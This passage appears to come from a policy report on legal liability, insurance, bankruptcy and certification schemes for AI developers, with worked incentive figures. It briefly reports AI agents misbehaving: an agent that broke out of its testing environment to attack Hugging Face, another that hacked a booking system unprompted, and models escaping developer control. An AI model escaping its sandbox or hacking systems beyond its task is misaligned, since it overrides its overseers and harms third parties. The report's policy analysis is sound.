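Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). They would add criminal penalties to civil ones. The senators behind the effort argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal penalties could matter most for a developer that can't pay for all the harm it does, because bankruptcy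 wouldn't keep its managers out of prison.

The effect of either bill would depend on how much fault its final text required victims to prove. With the figures used earlier, a bill that required them only to trace the attack to the developer would raise h from 0.5 to 0.8. A bill that also required them to prove carelessness would mainly help victims whose claims courts now reject for other reasons, such as people who suffered only financial losses.

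Other proposals are closer to negligence law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. That duty might add little for victims, who can already sue for carelessness in state courts.

Anthropic's draft bill aims to prevent disasters, and its main provisions give victims no new claim for damages. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1bn in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

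Anthropic's draft bill might weaken existing law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A federal court would have to consider how blocking the model could hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the pre-emption wording.

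### Strict liability in Europe, fault in China

The European Union's new product liability directive explicitly treats software, including AI that people use over the internet, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defect even if they were careful. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If an AI agent wiped a family's computer, the family could claim for their lost photographs, but a professional photographer couldn't claim for the loss of a client's photographs.

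Victims also get help with proof:

1. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

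The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member countries may remove this defence. Where the defence remains, developers have less reason to look for new dangers, which is the problem Weil hoped strict liability would solve.

The directive doesn't cover harm to businesses, purely financial losses or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims of these harms prove negligence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These victims depend on each country's negligence rules.

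Regulators can also fine developers under the EU's AI Act, which requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or almost $2bn for a company with $65bn in revenue. With a 20% chance of discovery, a fine of that size alone would deter the developer in the base case. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the EU has only just begun to enforce the Act.

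China has no special liability law for AI. Its Civil Code holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but generally makes other companies pay only if they were at fault. In one case, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a college and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued, but a court in Hangzhou ruled that the promise didn't bind the company and that the chatbot was a service, so the user had to prove fault. China relies more on controls before release than on liability, and many chatbots must pass through a security assessment before companies can offer them to the public.

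### How much is at stake?

Anthropic's revenue was running at $65bn a year by October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). At that rate, about eight minutes of revenue would cover the largest fine for a violation of SB 53.

Lawsuits could cost more. If each of the 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI ended in a payment of $50m, which would be very high for a single death, the total would be $1.65bn. That is about 0.2% of OpenAI's value, which Florida's complaint puts at more than $850bn. The payments could still lead OpenAI to change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers, because that change might cost far less than $1.65bn.

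AI developers have paid a large sum for harm to strangers in one area, copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5bn for downloading pirated copies of about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book. American copyright law allows fixed damages for each work, even if the owner can't prove a loss. Most people harmed by an AI agent can't claim fixed damages, so an attack that costs a million strangers $50 each may never reach a court unless lawyers can combine the claims.

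### Which third-party harms does the law miss?

A business attacked by an AI agent could have a weak claim for compensation in both the EU and the US. The EU directive excludes businesses, and American negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses. The main US federal computer crime law lets some victims of hacking sue, but it applies to people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. If an agent chose the target by itself, it's unclear whose intention counts. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face may settle some of these questions.

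Models that a company uses only internally create another gap. The EU directive applies once a company has put a product on the market or into service, and the strict liability route in the AI LEAD Act depends on a defect at the time of sale or distribution. If an unreleased model escaped from a test, its developer could argue that it had never sold the model. Victims would then have to prove negligence, even though only the company might know how the test had gone wrong.

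Finally, damages require an injury. A developer that takes a 1% risk of killing thousands of people and harms no one owes no damages, and it can take the same risk with its next model. Regulators could fine it if it broke a published plan or lied about its tests, but in California it may be able to avoid even a fine by wording its plan carefully.

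## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

A court can order an AI developer to pay for all the harm it has done, but victims can't collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award. Damages beyond what the company can pay do nothing to deter it.

In the base case, the developer can pay only $10bn of the $30bn of harm, and its expected penalty of $130m is less than the $200m it gains by skipping its tests. If it could pay the full $30bn, its expected liability would rise from $50m to $150m and its total penalty to $230m, so it would finish the tests. It would have to be able to pay at least $24bn for the penalty to match the gain.

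*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company takes too little care when it could cause more harm than its assets can cover, because it counts only the harm it could pay for. A developer with $10bn in assets treats a $30bn accident as a $10bn one. Such a company also does too much of the dangerous activity, because it bears only part of the activity's cost to society.

A judgment-proof company has even less reason to limit the size of an accident. Suppose a developer with $10bn could cut the damage from $30bn to $12bn by restricting how many outside computers its model can reach. The public would lose $18bn less, but the developer would lose its $10bn either way, so it would gain nothing from the restriction.

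Such a company won't voluntarily buy enough insurance either. In the base case, a fair premium for full cover against the extra risk would be $150m, while going without insurance costs the developer only $50m. The other $100m would protect victims, who don't choose the policy.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had settled with Megan Garcia and several other families in January, but other families and some states still had claims against it. According to filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the causes were high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent about $10m a month on computing in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month, so it would probably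 have been in trouble even without the lawsuits.

The lawsuits deterred buyers. Before the bankruptcy, a bank approached about 28 potential buyers or partners and received one proposal, which the company couldn't use. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a court declaration that those approached liked the product but thought the legal and regulatory problems were too great. Liability can therefore hurt a company's owners before any jury awards damages, by lowering the price they can sell for.

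A buyer can avoid much of a developer's liability by buying its assets in bankruptcy. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. In early December an acquisition company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, brand and AI models. It bid more than $32m, including $24.7m in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20m for a licence to some of the technology. A judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

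*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November requires the court to find that the buyer isn't liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. If the judge agrees, people the chatbots had already harmed could claim only against what was left of the old company and against others involved, such as Google. The buyer would pay for harm it caused later. This isn't necessarily bad for claimants, because a buyer will pay more for a business without old lawsuits, and creditors share the proceeds.

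Filing for bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company, so injured people have to wait with its other creditors. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy come first, and ordinary creditors share the rest in proportion to their claims. If $40m remained and those claims came to $400m, each creditor would receive ten cents on the dollar.

It is still unclear how much Character.AI's claimants will get. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debt at more than $50m, and the value of the undecided lawsuits is not yet known. The two winning bids include $44.7m in cash, but Disney had already paid $7.5m of that before the bankruptcy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, also mentions that the company had $59.4m in cash, although it was still losing money every month.

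When a developer goes bankrupt, people who have been harmed but haven't sued could lose their chance to claim compensation. Character.ai argued that its 163 million users weren't creditors and that it could notify them of its bankruptcy case through its blog and app instead of by post (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A teenager's parents might learn of the bankruptcy only after the deadline for claims.

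Character.AI had lost much of its value long before it went bankrupt. Siegler (2026) points out in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Google paid $2.7bn in a deal with the company in August 2024. Much of that money went to investors and founders, and Garcia sued two months later. In 2026 Disney hired the chief executive and most of the remaining staff. A developer's ability to pay, D in the compliance condition, is therefore what it has left when a court awards damages, which can be far less than the company was worth when it took the risk.

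Safety promises may not survive a sale. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but the November contract did not require the buyer to meet any such standards after closing. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale and asked, among other things, that the buyer keep the company's original privacy promises.

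### Could the largest developers pay?

Character.AI was far smaller than the companies building the most advanced models. Anthropic raised $81.3bn by selling shares in November 2026, and Google's parent company earns more than $100bn a year. Either might be able to pay for a $30bn accident. The developer in the base case more closely resembles a smaller competitor, or a large one that has already committed most of its money to data centres.

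Even the largest developers couldn't pay for the disasters that worry safety researchers most. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), law student Ben Gil Friedman compares such disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Friedman argues that an AI system could help someone spread a worse virus.

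A high valuation is also a poor guide to what a company could pay. In its complaint, Florida valued OpenAI at more than $850bn, but most of that value depends on the profits investors expect in the future. After an AI catastrophe, investors would expect lawsuits, new regulation and fewer customers, so the shares would be worth much less just when the company had to sell them to pay victims.

### Minimum assets and oil wells

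Governments could require developers to hold enough money to pay for the harm. In the base case, a developer with $24bn set aside for victims would finish its tests. The money would have to stay where owners and lenders couldn't take it, or the requirement would fail in the same way as Character.AI's past valuations.

A minimum asset requirement would force small companies out of the market, including careful ones whose products do more good than harm. Shavell made this objection in a 2005 paper on such requirements. A university spin-off with a useful model and $50m in the bank could not meet a $24bn requirement, however many tests it ran.

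A bond is a cheaper version of the same idea. The company pays a fee to an insurer, which promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the company fails to meet its obligations. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law that made oil and gas producers post bonds or similar security. Previously, many small producers could drill, go bankrupt and leave the state to seal their abandoned wells. Under the new rules, a producer could cover all its wells with a bond of

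- $25,000 for up to ten wells;
- $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells;
- $250,000 for 100 or more.

Small producers then did much less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, while some of the most expensive wells stopped producing. This is good evidence that companies take more care when bankruptcy no longer protects them, and that modest sums can be enough to bring this about.

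Setting a bond is harder for an AI developer than for an oil company. A state knows roughly what it costs to seal a well and can set the bond accordingly, and companies abandon wells often enough for insurers to learn which ones are likely to do it. Nobody has comparable figures for an escaped AI model. Bonds could still screen out developers that no insurer trusts. If that left fewer companies competing, it might also reduce the pressure to hurry, since in Gan's model the risk of catastrophe was lower with two companies than with three.

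### Can compulsory insurance replace the missing money?

Insurance lets a developer with $10bn cover a $30bn accident. The law could require full cover, so that victims could collect everything a court awarded. Whether this would make the developer more careful depends on how much the insurer can see of the developer's precautions.

If the insurer notices that the developer has skipped its tests, it raises the premium by $150m. Together with the $80m expected loss of reputation, this makes skipping them unprofitable. If the insurer doesn't notice, the premium stays the same and the developer faces no liability. Its total penalty falls from $130m to $80m, so insurance has made it less careful.

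Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else, such as an insurer, will bear the loss. Shavell's 2005 paper concluded that compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, but can do more harm than good if they can't.

Most insurers would see something in between. Suppose skipping the tests raises the premium by a share z of the full $150m. Full insurance then gives the developer a stronger incentive to test than no insurance if z is above a third, but the developer will finish its tests only if z is above 0.8.

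A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, lowers this threshold. If the developer had to pay the first $10bn itself and insured only the other $20bn, it would still expect to lose $50m of its own money. The premium could add as much as $100m to that, and z would have to exceed only 0.7. Even if the insurer noticed nothing, the developer's incentives would stay as they were.

Insurance can also correct for a developer underestimating the danger. An insurer that estimates the added risk at 1% will charge for a 1% risk, whatever the developer believes.

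### Do insurers reduce harm in practice?

In his study of regulation by insurance, Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them, require precautions or refuse to insure them. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

Trout argues that insurers can help most where other incentives are weak, such as when companies can't pay the damages they would owe, race for market share or underestimate rare disasters. Their potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm third parties. How much of that potential they achieve depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

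Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, are much more sceptical. Insurers sometimes make their customers safer, but they often fail to coordinate, or they underprice their policies to win business. If an insurer pays to discover a useful safety measure, its competitors may adopt it for free. An insurer whose strict inspections drive a customer to a competitor loses the premium without preventing any harm. Developers that choose their own auditors can likewise pick lenient ones.

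Cyber insurance is a close comparison. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability and insurance did little to improve computer security and will probably do little for AI safety either. For years, many cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves, and had poor evidence about which precautions worked. After a break-in, companies often had lawyers direct the investigation so that plaintiffs couldn't get the findings, which also made it harder for insurers to learn how to prevent future break-ins.

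Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020. They raised prices, and many began to require basic protections such as a second login step. This suggests that insurers can learn from frequent attacks with known remedies, after enough customers have suffered losses. They couldn't learn about catastrophic AI accidents this way unless several happened first.

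To avoid these failures, Trout proposes that the law require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, while leaving everyday risks to the ordinary insurance market. Ideally, one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would insure them all. Each developer would then bear part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, so it would want strict inspections. A single insurer also couldn't lose customers to a more lenient one, and would collect the full benefit of any safety research it funded.

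Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company that belongs to one business and insures only that business. A captive would leave the risk with the developer, so no outsider would have money at stake. Trout also thinks insurance would work best if the law held developers liable regardless of fault and directed all claims for a catastrophe to them. The insurer would then have less to gain from preparing a defence in court and could concentrate on preventing accidents.

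Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if more AI companies bought insurance, though it didn't fund this research. Trout acknowledges that such a mutual is unlikely to form without a legal requirement. Established developers could also use their control of the only permitted insurer to keep new competitors out. An independent board or a right to appeal a refusal of cover could reduce that risk.

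The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from markets with many competing insurers, so it doesn't refute a proposal for a single mutual. But a mutual still has to find out whether a model is dangerous. If its inspectors can't detect skipped tests, or the tests are unreliable, its premiums won't deter unsafe development.

### What could AI companies insure in 2026?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk was in "silent coverage", meaning policies for general liability, professional mistakes or cyberattacks that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The insurer may therefore be covering an AI agent without having considered the risk or charged for it.

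Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves victims dependent on the insured company's own money. It also removes any reason the insurer had to care how carefully the company used AI.

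Some insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly, with limits far below the cost of a catastrophe. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offered cover of up to $50m when it launched in 2025. In October that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the sum was much lower. Cover of $300m would pay for 1% of the harm in the base case.

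Insurers hesitate to cover AI risks partly because many customers could suffer losses at once. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers can spread the risk of house fires because most houses don't burn at the same time. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary insurers exclude losses from failures at these model providers for now, because those losses could bankrupt an insurer.

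Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so last year's losses came from much less capable systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test each system directly, as they might hire friendly hackers to test a company's network. In one survey, nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported having mature rules for autonomous agents.

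Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer individual businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data on accidents and agreed on standards. For catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer for model developers, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Many of them work for insurers or AI companies, both of which would benefit from a larger insurance market.

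### How nuclear operators share the cost

Nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry that could cause more harm than its companies could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, now divides the cost of an accident at an American power reactor into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The plant's own insurers | $500m per site |
| **Second** | Every reactor operator in the country | Up to about $166m per reactor, or nearly $16bn in all |
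| **Above both** | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed sum |

*The Price-Anderson scheme for large reactors, with the sums that have applied since January 2024.*

Operators pay the second layer only after an accident, and at most about $25m per reactor each year, so full payment could take seven years. Their liability is capped at the top of the second layer, a little over $16bn. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71m in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. But in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5tn yen, then roughly $190bn. A similar accident in the United States would leave victims and taxpayers with most of the cost.

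Price-Anderson makes much more money available than any one operator is likely to have. But it gives the operator at fault a weaker incentive to prevent accidents, because operators owe the same contribution to the second layer for each reactor, wherever the accident happened. If five AI developers had to split the cost of any $30bn accident equally, the careless developer in the base case would pay $6bn instead of $10bn, and its expected liability would fall from $50m to $30m.

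Sharing the cost can still lead companies to supervise each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from accidents and near misses. The payments under Price-Anderson were only one motive, since the operators also had a collective reputation to protect. Government inspectors were already watching every plant, so it is hard to say how much the liability scheme contributed to safety.

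### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would make the company at fault pay more of the cost. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He modelled it on the state funds that use money from other insurers to pay the customers of an insolvent insurer.

In the base case, the careless developer would pay its $10bn, and four rivals would split the remaining $20bn, or $5bn each if they paid equal shares. When one developer skips its tests, each rival's expected costs therefore rise by $25m, which gives the four a combined $100m incentive to stop it.

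| Arrangement | Borne by the careless developer | Borne by others | Developer's total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No scheme** | $50m | $100m, by victims | $130m |
| **Full insurance, but the insurer notices nothing** | $0 | $150m, by the insurer | $80m |
| **Five developers share equally** | $30m | $120m, by rivals | $110m |
| **Shared residual liability** | $50m | $100m, by rivals | $130m |
| **Enough assets, or an insurer that sees everything** | $150m | $0 | $230m |

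*Who bears the expected damages of $150m when a developer skips its tests. The total penalty includes $80m of reputation, and skipping the tests gains $200m.*

Shared residual liability doesn't change the careless developer's own calculation, so it works only if rivals act on their new incentive. Friedman suggests that developers could agree to outside audits or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Congress could remove doubts about competition law by explicitly allowing agreements on safety.

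Developers would also have more reason to give away safety tools. Today, a company that invents a better way to detect dangerous behaviour gains little if its rivals use it. Under Friedman's scheme, a tool that prevented the extra 1% risk at one rival would save each of the others $25m in expected costs, so they might share it even if they refused to share anything else.

Policing a rival is harder. The other developers already lose $150m of business when one of them skips its tests, and in the race models they respond by cutting their own tests. Another $100m of expected losses will change that response only if they can inspect the rival and punish it. Companies might also exaggerate a competitor's risks to slow it down. An independent inspector that they all paid for would be more credible than rivals.

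Friedman recognizes the risk of moral hazard. If the rivals had to pay everything above $5bn, the careless developer's expected liability would fall to $25m. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before anyone else contributes. But he thinks it could sometimes be wise to keep the company in business, for example if it was close to a breakthrough in safety or if a less careful foreign company might hire its researchers. The company could then repay its rivals over time.

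He would also charge riskier companies a larger share of their rivals' excess damages. His suggested formula includes computing power, model size and revenue from AI, which are easy to measure but are poor measures of how careful a company is. Two equally large companies would owe the same share even if only one finished its tests. To reward safety, the formula would need information from inspections, and developers would then dispute every inspection.

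Shared residual liability does nothing for victims who can't win in court. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely hold developers liable, other developers will have little to fear from the scheme. It would therefore add most to a law that gave victims a good chance of winning, such as the strict liability bills before Congress and state legislatures.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

A large enough harm would exhaust the money in any scheme. If all the leading AI developers could together raise $1tn for victims, that would cover the $30bn accident more than thirty times over but only a sixteenth of the pandemic's estimated cost to the United States. They would probably raise much less after a catastrophe, because their share prices would fall together.

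An insurer can be judgment-proof too. If it has $100bn and insures a developer against $16tn of harm, it can't lose more than $100bn, so it has no reason to charge for harm beyond that amount or to try to prevent it. A government can promise more, but it would collect the money from taxpayers, many of whom would be victims. A developer that expects a government rescue also has less to fear from a disaster.

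If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or pay compensation. Even a disaster that killed far fewer people could destroy the courts and banks that compensation depends on. A selfish developer would pay nothing for insurance against human extinction, and an insurer could sell it cheaply because it would never have to pay a claim.

A government could instead charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Punitive damages after near misses do this in part, but only if a smaller accident comes first. A yearly fee equal to the expected harm would apply even without an accident. If a catastrophe would cost $100tn, a developer that created a 0.01% chance of it each year would owe $10bn a year, and one that created a 1% chance would owe $1tn.

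The government would have to know which of those figures was closer to the truth. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or more. Those estimates covered all AI development, and there is even less evidence about the risk from one company's model. If the fee turned out to be too low, no later payment could correct the mistake, so for these dangers a government would have to decide in advance what developers may build.

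## Should certificates and honest reports reduce liability?

Reputation works only if people find out what a developer did, but liability gives the developer a reason to hide it. Some policymakers therefore want a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields developers from some liability if they meet stated conditions. These might include passing an outside inspection or promptly reporting their own accidents.

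### Why a company may prefer not to know

Suppose a model nearly causes the base case's $30bn accident, and the same fault has a 1% chance of causing it later. An investigation would cost the developer $10m and halve that chance. Its report would also show that managers knew of the danger, which would raise h, the chance that the developer has to pay after an accident, from 0.5 to 0.9.

The developer expects to pay $50m (0.01 × 0.5 × $10bn) without the investigation and $45m (0.005 × 0.9 × $10bn) with it. The $5m saving doesn't cover the investigation's cost, so the developer doesn't investigate, although doing so would spare the public $150m of expected harm.

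Legal privilege can offer a way around this. American courts generally let a company withhold legal advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit. If the developer's lawyers can keep the report secret, h stays at 0.5 and the expected liability falls to $25m. The investigation is then worth its cost, but customers, insurers and other developers never learn what it found.

Companies often do this after cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could see the findings. Lawyers also often refused to give insurers anything in writing. So a company could pay for an investigation without its security staff getting clear advice on preventing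 the next attack.

Courts don't always accept these claims of privilege. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on a large data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The ruling gave lawyers a reason to advise clients to share such reports with fewer people.

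Researchers can learn from interviews what lawyers do, but not how many later attacks the lawyers' secrecy made possible. Trout and colleagues see no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. They warn that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Anthropic can already remove legally privileged material from METR's public reports, so a developer might keep an awkward finding private by involving its lawyers early.

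### Protection in exchange for a certificate

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving AI developers protection from tort claims, such as negligence and product liability, in exchange for certification. Dean Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification.

As in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, a government commission would license and audit private certifiers, but developers could choose whether to join one. Each certifier would set safety and security standards and audit its members every year. While a developer held a certificate, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that others caused by misusing its models.

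A developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (much more careless than ordinary negligence requires). A certifier could also withdraw the protection from a developer that broke the certifier's standards. The commission could close a certifier that was negligent, for example by ignoring a member's violations.

Under the safe harbour, victims couldn't sue the developer of a certified model if a thief used it to plan a fraud, but they could if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people by itself. The safe harbour would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agent had broken out of its testing environment. States could also keep suing over false safety claims, because consumer protection laws are separate from tort law.

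AI agents make it harder to distinguish misuse from malfunction. An Australian man's agent hacked a booking system to get him a place in a sold-out fitness class, apparently without being asked to hack anything. A developer would probably call the hack misuse, while the person who lost the place would call it a malfunction.

California considered a similar trade in SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill failed, so no court has ruled on how much protection a certificate would give.

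### Is an AI model like a telephone?

Ball argues that courts are bad at handling the misuse of a technology that people use for almost everything. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime.

Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and asks whether an owner who sells the water should be liable for everything the buyers then do. Negligence law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, but Ball doubts that this limit would protect a company selling intelligence, since intelligence plays a part in every human action.

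Ball also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed an American, Anthropic would be the easiest of the three companies to sue, even if one of the others was more to blame. Ball adds that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

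AI developers can do more than phone companies to prevent misuse, which weakens the comparison between them. The safeguards Ball lists include monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick. A phone company doesn't listen to calls and decide whether to help with each one. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries he compares with AI are heavily regulated, whereas his scheme would be voluntary for developers.

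When a thief can't pay, the victim must bear the loss if a careless developer doesn't, even though the victim could usually have done much less than the developer to prevent the theft. The developer's contracts with its users don't solve this problem, because the victim never agreed to them.

### What would the protection remove?

Suppose a safeguard against misuse costs $20m and prevents $100m of expected harm, $30m of which the developer would otherwise expect to pay. Under ordinary liability, the developer buys the safeguard. But if certified developers owe victims nothing and the certifier doesn't require the safeguard, a certified developer saves $20m by leaving it out.

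Ball wants certifiers to demand more than ordinary care. He also thinks a certificate could matter a great deal to large business customers, so a developer would want to keep it. But that gives the developer a reason to meet the standard, not to exceed it. Under negligence law, a jury can already count a certificate in a developer's favour and still find the precautions inadequate. Ball's safe harbour would prevent that finding unless the victim could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness.

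Certifiers may also win business by being lenient, as Weil warned about auditors whom developers choose and pay. Ball answers that when the commission closes a certifier, every developer it certified loses protection. If companies A and B both choose a lax certifier, and the commission closes it after B's model causes a disaster, A loses its protection too, so A has a reason to look for a stricter certifier.

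This threat is weaker if one certifier covers most of the leading developers. Closing that certifier would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including the careful ones, so the commission might hesitate. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. He suggests other safeguards, such as making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

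Victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be poor or impossible to find. Ball points out that the American programme for vaccine injuries, which handles claims administratively, delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in tort cases. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his proposal doesn't include one.

Trout and colleagues also warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. Under Ball's plan, a certifier that misjudges a developer may lose its licence but, unlike an insurer, does not automatically owe the victims anything.

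### When is the trade worth making?

Certification can still help if it exposes enough misconduct. In the compliance condition, less liability is worth accepting when

**rise in q × R > Δp × fall in hD**

Here q is the chance that skipped tests become known, and R is the reputation the developer then loses. Suppose the accident in the base case would come from users' misuse. Full immunity removes $50m of expected liability, so q has to rise by more than 0.125 to increase the total penalty. It has to rise further to deter the developer, because the total penalty must exceed the $200m the developer gains by skipping its tests.

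| Legal rule | Expected liability | q that keeps the total penalty at $130m | q that brings it to $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current law** | $50m | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| **Presumption of reasonable care, h = 0.3** | $30m | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| **Damages capped at $4bn** | $20m | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| **Immunity with exceptions, h = 0.1** | $10m | 0.3 | 0.475 |
| **Full immunity** | $0 | 0.325 | 0.5 |

*Illustrative figures for the base case. The values of h are assumptions.*

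Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Victims already have to prove negligence, so the effect depends on how much extra evidence courts demand. Ball would accept this version but thinks some developers might not join the certification scheme for such a weak benefit.

He also suggests limiting immunity to smaller accidents, such as those with less than $500m of property damage. Above that level, the developer would have either a presumption in its favour or no protection. With no protection above the limit, the expected liability for the $30bn accident would stay at $50m, and any increase in q would be a clear gain. That version is the safest for catastrophes, but someone would have to estimate the damage before a court could decide whether the victims may sue. Ball proposes that the law name a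 neutral party to make the estimate.

A cap on damages does the reverse, because it leaves liability for small accidents unchanged and reduces it for the largest ones. A $10bn cap wouldn't affect the developer in the base case, because that developer can't pay more than $10bn anyway, but it would weaken a richer competitor's incentives.

The trade is hardest to justify when the victims are strangers, because R may then be small. If R were $50m, raising q from 0.2 to 1 would add only $40m to the penalty, less than the $50m that full immunity removes. Immunity also removes a larger penalty when the developer can pay for more of the harm. A developer that could pay for all $30bn faces an expected liability of $150m, and with R at $400m, q would have to rise by 0.375 to replace it.

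The threat of losing the certificate improves these figures. Suppose the certificate is worth $100m to the developer in avoided lawsuits and extra sales. That is more than the $70m it would make by staying out and skipping its tests, so it has a reason to join. Once certified, it would lose the certificate as well as $400m of reputation if caught skipping tests. A q above 0.4 would then deter it from skipping them, even with full immunity.

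### Going easier on companies that report

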